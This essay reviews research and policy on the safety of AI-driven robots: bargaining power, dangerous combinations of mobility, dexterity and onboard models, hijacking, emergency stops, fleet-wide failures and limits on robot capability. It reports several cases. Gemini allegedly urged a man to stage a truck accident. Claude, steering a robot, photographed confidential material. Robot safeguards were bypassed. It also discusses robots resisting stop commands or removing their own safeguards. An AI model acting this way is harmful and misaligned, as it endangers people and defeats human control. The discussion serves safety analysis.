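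Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about AI replacing mental work, but how much bargaining power people keep would depend on robots' physical skill. If AI took over every office job but robots still couldn't repair a power line, the people who could repair it would have considerable leverage. They would lose that leverage once robots could do the repairs. This loss wouldn't count as AI acting against human control, and it could happen even if P(motive) were zero for every machine.

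Davidson's main objection, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that this process would concentrate power among some people rather than take it from everyone. Wages might disappear, but people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. Davidson finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

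The objection is persuasive about the people at the top, but much less so about everyone else. Someone who owns no robots and whose work nobody needs would depend on the generosity of robot owners. Even an owner's income is secure only while a government protects property, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how governments could lose their reasons to protect ordinary citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding toward disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, although people have often organized to change how their societies use a technology. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major conflict, possibly before the technology itself arrives. Davidson also thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand and correct it. But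 a strike can win concessions only while someone needs the strikers' work, so opposition that began after robots had taken over the work on power lines and in chip factories would have lost one of its strongest tools.

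## Which physical abilities make a robot more dangerous?

Robots could reduce people's influence just by doing their jobs well, but they could also injure people or break things. How much damage a robot could do depends partly on its body. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND concluded that the robots posing the greatest risk to national security would be those that can move around freely, handle objects dexterously, and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

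A robot with all three would also be extremely useful, and an attacker could exploit the same abilities. Vermeer and colleagues therefore consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialized ones.

### Why the combination matters

They don't calculate how much risk each ability adds, but an example shows why the combination is more dangerous than each ability alone. Suppose a house has eight rooms with 30 movable objects in each. A robot arm bolted to the kitchen counter can handle at most the 30 objects in the kitchen. A wheeled robot without arms can reach all eight rooms but can't pick anything up. If someone mounts the arm on the wheeled robot, it can handle all 240 objects and carry any of them to any room, such as a knife from the kitchen to a child's bedroom.

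| Machine | Moves around | Handles objects | Carries a general model | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Yes | No | No | It can't pick things up or open doors |
| AI-driven arm bolted to a counter | No | Yes | Possibly | Its reach |
| Humanoid directed from a distant server | Yes | Yes | No | Someone can cut the connection to its planner |
| Humanoid with its own general model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its strength, its battery and the people nearby |

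Onboard computing makes a robot more independent, though its importance is less obvious because a large model on a server can already direct a robot. If a robot gets its plans from a server, the company can cut it off or correct the model for every customer at once. A robot that carries its own planner would keep working after losing its network connection.

Developers have good reasons to run a robot's model on the robot itself. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a paper from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, points out that delays and dropped connections are serious problems for a moving machine, and that self-driving cars already do their planning on board. But anyone who has such a robot also has its model, which makes the model harder to protect from tampering.

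The institute adds constant sensing and expressive faces to the list. Robots need cameras and microphones that run continuously, which threatens privacy and could help a robot evade control. A robot can't wait for a room to empty unless it can tell whether anyone is there. Vermeer and colleagues would allow robot vacuums in most homes and offices but, largely because of sensing, ban them from the Oval Office, where the danger of spying and sabotage far outweighs the labor saved. People may also trust a robot with an expressive face more readily and so give it more access.

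Physical practice might also make a model more intelligent in general, though this is more speculative. Alt and colleagues note that many cognitive scientists and roboticists think some abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of how objects move, are easier to learn by acting on the world. If that is true of AI, training a robot to do chores might also improve its planning, which would make it more capable at tasks other than chores. In Anthropic's robot dog experiments, by contrast, general improvements made Claude better at operating a robot.

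### A hacked Roomba and a hacked humanoid

Vermeer and colleagues are clearly right that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, but the two machines don't differ in the same way on motive, capacity and access.

In both cases, the motive comes from the intruder. A better body doesn't make the robot itself more hostile, but it might attract more intruders because they could do more with it.

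Someone who took control of a household robot could do far more with a skilled humanoid than with an early Roomba. They could use the humanoid to handle nearly any tool in the house, while they could bump the Roomba into furniture or drive it under a person's feet.

Hands can give a robot access that nobody meant to grant. A closed door keeps a robot vacuum out of a room, but a humanoid robot in the same home can open the door, so the owner would have to lock it.

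Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of hijacking either machine, and would do $500 worth of damage with the vacuum or $200,000 worth with the humanoid. The expected damage is 50 cents a year for the vacuum and $200 for the humanoid. If the humanoid is such an attractive target that its chance of being hijacked rises to 1 in 200, the expected damage is $1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

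The comparison changes if the danger comes from the robot's own planner. A simple Roomba has no planner, so it would not resist human control. A humanoid directed by a general-purpose model could have a motive to resist. The hacking example shows how much damage a robot could do if someone or something with a harmful goal were directing it, but it gives no reason to think that the humanoid would resist.

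### Human attackers and misaligned AI

In most of the scenarios that Vermeer and colleagues describe, people hijack robots. The attackers are individuals, organized groups or hostile states, and the possible harm ranges from stalking and extortion to something like a war. Vermeer and colleagues' table of threats has no separate row for misaligned AI. They leave out robots that an enemy country builds and openly sends into battle.

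Vermeer and colleagues discuss misaligned AI mainly in two places. They first say that either a capable adversary or a misaligned AGI could coordinate attacks on infrastructure across the United States. They later suggest that a hostile state, or even a "rogue AGI agent", could hack many robots through a flaw they share and send them all malicious instructions.

Their most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach using vehicles, drones and trains. It would directly endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. If robots had taken over most repair work by then, there might be too few trained people to restore services.

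The machines in this scenario are dangerous mainly because they are heavy, fast or numerous, and few would need dexterous hands. A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 meters per second has about 68 joules. A 2,000-kilogram car at 15 meters per second (about 34 miles per hour) has 225,000 joules, more than 3,000 times as much. Dexterity matters more for harm indoors, where a robot could use tools, open cupboards or single out one person. Which abilities are most dangerous therefore depends on the type of harm.

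The Physical AI Safety Institute, which treats misalignment separately from malicious use, argues that an AI system with a harmful goal often has to persuade a person to do the physical work, whereas a capable robot would let it do the work itself. The institute cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage an accident that would destroy a truck at Miami's airport. The man gave up when the truck didn't arrive.

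According to the institute, this human bottleneck would not have held back a robot. But a robot would not have found a truck either, and the man was apparently willing to wait for one. If the allegation is true, the case is better evidence that a chatbot can find a willing helper than that it needs a robot. The institute accepts that AI systems can currently get people to do things more easily than they could do them with a robot, though it expects this to change soon.

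Safeguards trained into the model give limited protection against human attackers. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly bypassed them on commercial robots.

### What a body changes apart from skill

Connecting a model to a robot can increase the danger even if the model stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define "embodiment gain" as the improvement that comes from combining an AI model with physical sensors and motors, and they expect it to become more important.

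Embodiment gain complicates safety testing because developers do much of it before release, on the model alone. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* explains that an output's consequences can depend on where the sensors are, how long commands take to arrive, what the robot is carrying and how strong its motors are. The model's developer may not know these details, and the robot's manufacturer may know little about the model. Goemans and colleagues conclude that several companies in the supply chain would have to coordinate.

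A model that behaves well in text may not behave as well when it controls a robot. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes an experiment in which Claude, while steering a robot, agreed to photograph confidential material for a user, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. This suggests that developers can't treat a refusal in chat as proof of how a robot will behave. It isn't evidence that a body makes a model resist human control, because Claude was obeying a bad request.

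Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that a robot's physical actions are harder to judge than a chatbot's answers, because the same movement can be safe or harmful depending on the situation. Developers can write a fixed rule that a chatbot must never give instructions for a bomb, but a robot pouring boiling water makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

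#### Harm that nobody can undo

Nobody can reverse a burn, so a person who wants to correct a robot may have to act before the harm happens. In office work, a company can often restore a deleted file from a backup, and a worker can correct a bad edit the next day. An off switch that works five seconds too late will usually still protect a document, but it won't prevent a robot from injuring someone's hand.

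A robot can undo some of its actions, such as moving a chair, but not others, such as pouring medicine down the sink. A designer could let it move chairs freely and require approval before it throws anything away. This safeguard would still depend partly on the robot's perception, because it would fail if the robot mistook medicine for an empty bottle.

#### When stopping is dangerous

A chatbot can usually stop at any moment without hurting anyone. A robot that stops while it is lowering a patient into a bath might drop the patient or leave them trapped, and a drone whose motors stop will fall. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe place to wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land would need to crash where it wouldn't kill anyone.

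Resistance is harder to recognize in a robot that can decide for itself when stopping is safe. If a robot keeps moving for ten seconds after its owner says "stop", it may be putting a patient down safely, or it may be finishing a chore it was told to abandon. The more freedom the robot has to make that decision, the longer it could carry on before anyone noticed a problem.

Barez wants a physical emergency brake that works even when the AI fails. For a robot that lifts people, freezing the arms would not be enough. A separate, much simpler controller could take over as soon as someone pressed the button, lower whatever the robot was holding, and cut the power within a fixed time that the planner could not change.

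#### Slow recalls and shared faults

If a manufacturer had 10,000 robots in people's homes and 50 technicians who could each visit eight homes a day, disabling every robot by hand would take 25 working days. A remote command could do it in minutes, but only if the robots stayed connected. Alt and colleagues warn that permanent connections create security and privacy risks. An intruder who captured the shutdown command could stop every robot at once, including those holding patients.

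Robots that run the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Goemans and colleagues discuss this risk for AI in general. They call it monoculture, where one or a few models dominate and a subtle flaw in one of them appears everywhere.

Suppose each of the 10,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one robot will fail each day, and more than five will fail on the same day about once every four or five years. If the failures instead come from a fault in the shared model that always affects every robot, the average is still one a day, but all 10,000 will fail together about once every 27 years on average, with no failures in between. Hospitals that could treat one injured person a day could not treat 10,000 at once.

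Real fleets would be somewhere in between, because robots in different homes face different conditions. Sharing a model also helps, because one correction can fix every robot. But a second robot running the same model would be a poor safety inspector, because it would tend to miss whatever the first one missed.

### How much do existing safeguards cover?

A single robot can usually harm only people close to it, and they can often get away. Unlike a computer virus, it can't send copies of itself around the world. There are also so few humanoids today that a fault in every one of them would not come close to threatening humanity. These limits are a strong objection to treating today's humanoids as a catastrophic risk. The objection is weaker for cars and drones, which are already numerous, and it will weaken for humanoids if a few AI models come to control millions of them.

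Engineers also have decades of experience making robots safe. Perlo and colleagues list international standards that cover emergency stops for industrial robots and reliable sensing for service robots. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, covers hazards ranging from unsafe materials to people getting trapped inside a machine. Many of these protections don't depend on why a robot is misbehaving. A button that cuts power to the motors will stop a robot whether it has a broken sensor, an intruder controls it, or its planner isn't following its owner's instructions.

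Such protections are harder to apply in a home. Barez explains that older industrial standards assume engineers can map a robot's path and put a cage or laser tripwire around it. Alt and colleagues add that most robots whose work involves contact still need fences or similar equipment, and that existing standards cover harm from impact but not less direct harm, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler. Self-driving cars are a limited guide because they should avoid touching anything, while a household robot has to touch almost everything. Barez also proposes a zone around people that the robot's arms can't enter. This would work for a robot that cooks but not for one that helps someone get dressed.

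The Machinery Regulation forbids machines from going beyond their defined task and space, but a robot that people buy to do anything they ask has no clearly defined task. The regulation also requires that it always be possible to correct a machine. Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting its actions as they happen or sending it a new model, and who would be responsible.

Record-keeping is another gap. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. Without such records, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a robot that did not follow its owner's command was resisting or had not detected it.

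Perlo and colleagues also cite reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The increase might have come from a faster pace of work as much as from the AI, but existing rules did not prevent it.

### Ability or granted power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think the debate pays too much attention to capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. People fear that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power, whereas many researchers try to make powerful systems safe by giving them good goals.

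They suggest several methods from other branches of engineering. Under "least privilege", a system has access only to what its task requires, so a cleaning robot might have no permission to use the stove. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a set limit, so the robot might shut down if it pushed against something with more than a certain force.

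Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test AI systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more responsibility.

This argument is convincing for a robot whose faults show early, but less so for one like the coffee robot, whose good record would stop being evidence of how it will behave as soon as it got stronger arms. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. They regard this as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect deception.

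Capability and power are also harder to separate in a robot than in a chatbot. A language model that isn't connected to other systems can affect the world only through the people who read its answers, but a robot can change its surroundings as soon as someone switches it on. Its owner can forbid it to open the front door, but this works only while the robot obeys, whereas a lock it can't open works even if it disobeys. The more dexterous a robot is, the more its owner has to rely on physical barriers rather than permissions.

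Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one situation in which an accident could be catastrophic. If a single AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehavior might destroy data on a huge scale. They think such concentrated power would be a bigger problem than the accident, and they favor decentralization. In the example of the 10,000 robots, if the fleet were divided among five independently developed models, the worst failures would usually affect 2,000 robots instead of 10,000 but happen about five times as often, so the average number of robot failures would stay the same.

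### Limiting what robots can do

Vermeer and colleagues borrow a principle called "least functionality" from cybersecurity. A manufacturer would give a robot only the hardware and software that its task requires, and would have to justify anything more. A robot that only vacuums would have no arms, and its motors would be no stronger than vacuuming requires.

| Limit | What it reduces | What could still go wrong | Main cost |
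|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized body | Capacity | A vacuum could still spy on people or trip them | Households need several machines |
| Lower speed and force | Capacity | The robot could still leave the stove on | Slower work and less lifting |
| Exclusion from certain places | Access | Harm anywhere else | People have to do the work there |
| Narrow AI in place of a general model | Capacity, and perhaps motive | Hijacking | The robot copes with fewer new tasks |
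| Updates only at an authorized charging station | Intruders' access | A faulty official update | Robots away from a station wait for urgent fixes |

Cost pressure kept the first Roomba's abilities close to the minimum it needed to clean floors. But a general-purpose robot may be cheaper than 20 specialized machines, even though it has abilities that no single job requires. Regulators would now have to require limits on robots' abilities that manufacturers once accepted to save money.

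Speed limits make collisions less harmful. Halving the walking speed of the 60-kilogram humanoid reduces its energy from about 68 joules to 17. But the same limit lengthens an hour-long cleaning job to 100 minutes if the robot spends 40 minutes of that hour walking. Limiting force involves a similar trade-off. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength of robots that care for elderly people, but a limit low enough to prevent injury may leave the robot unable to lift a patient.

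Restrictions by location can be more selective. For example, transmitters around an oil refinery could signal robots to keep away. This works only if the robot obeys the signal, and a hijacked or resisting robot might not, so sensitive sites would still need walls and locks.

Their strictest suggestion is to ban AGI from the systems that control mobile robots. Narrow AI would run the robots instead, though a general model could help create that AI in advance under human supervision. The ban would remove the planner most likely to have a motive to act against human control. It would also remove much of what makes newer robots useful, and companies already use general-purpose models to supervise these robots. Regulators would have to decide which models count as AGI, and a company could argue that its model falls just short.

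Some of the proposals conflict. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning wireless reception except from authorized sources, to make robots harder to hijack. If the ban cut robots off from planners on distant servers, manufacturers who wanted a general planner would have to build it into the robot, which would create the worst combination. The two bans would therefore need to be introduced together.

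Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all broad restrictions, and perhaps all, would have economic downsides. Companies might follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could struggle to check very large numbers of robots. Vermeer and colleagues favor restrictions that depend on the setting, and outright bans on a few combinations, such as armed general-purpose robots in civilian use.

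In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting a technology burdens companies and ordinary users for harms that other people might cause, before anyone knows whether those harms will happen. The US government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it, but it later reversed many of these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For robots, this might include manual controls on water pumps and enough trained people to make repairs without machines.

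They also argue that AI is hard to restrict because, unlike nuclear weapons, it has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This argument is weaker for robots, which need factories, motors and precision gears. An inspector can see whether a robot has arms and measure how strong they are. Controlling what software the robot will run next year is much harder, and Vermeer and colleagues worry that many robots may be just "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker. Limits built into the hardware would still apply after such an update.

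Safety doesn't always put a company at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars and find that the safer companies did better commercially. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its license. The sample is small, and the threat of losing a license partly explains the link between safety and success. Home robots have no established equivalent of this license, and Barez notes that it isn't yet clear whether the user, the manufacturer or the AI developer would be liable for an injury.

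Hardware limits would also be less reliable on a robot that could repair itself. Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with access to its own hardware might be able to remove its safeguards. Replacing a worn motor requires many of the same skills as fitting a stronger one or disconnecting an emergency stop. A robot good at maintaining robots may therefore need stricter supervision than one equally good at cooking, even if the two have identical hands.
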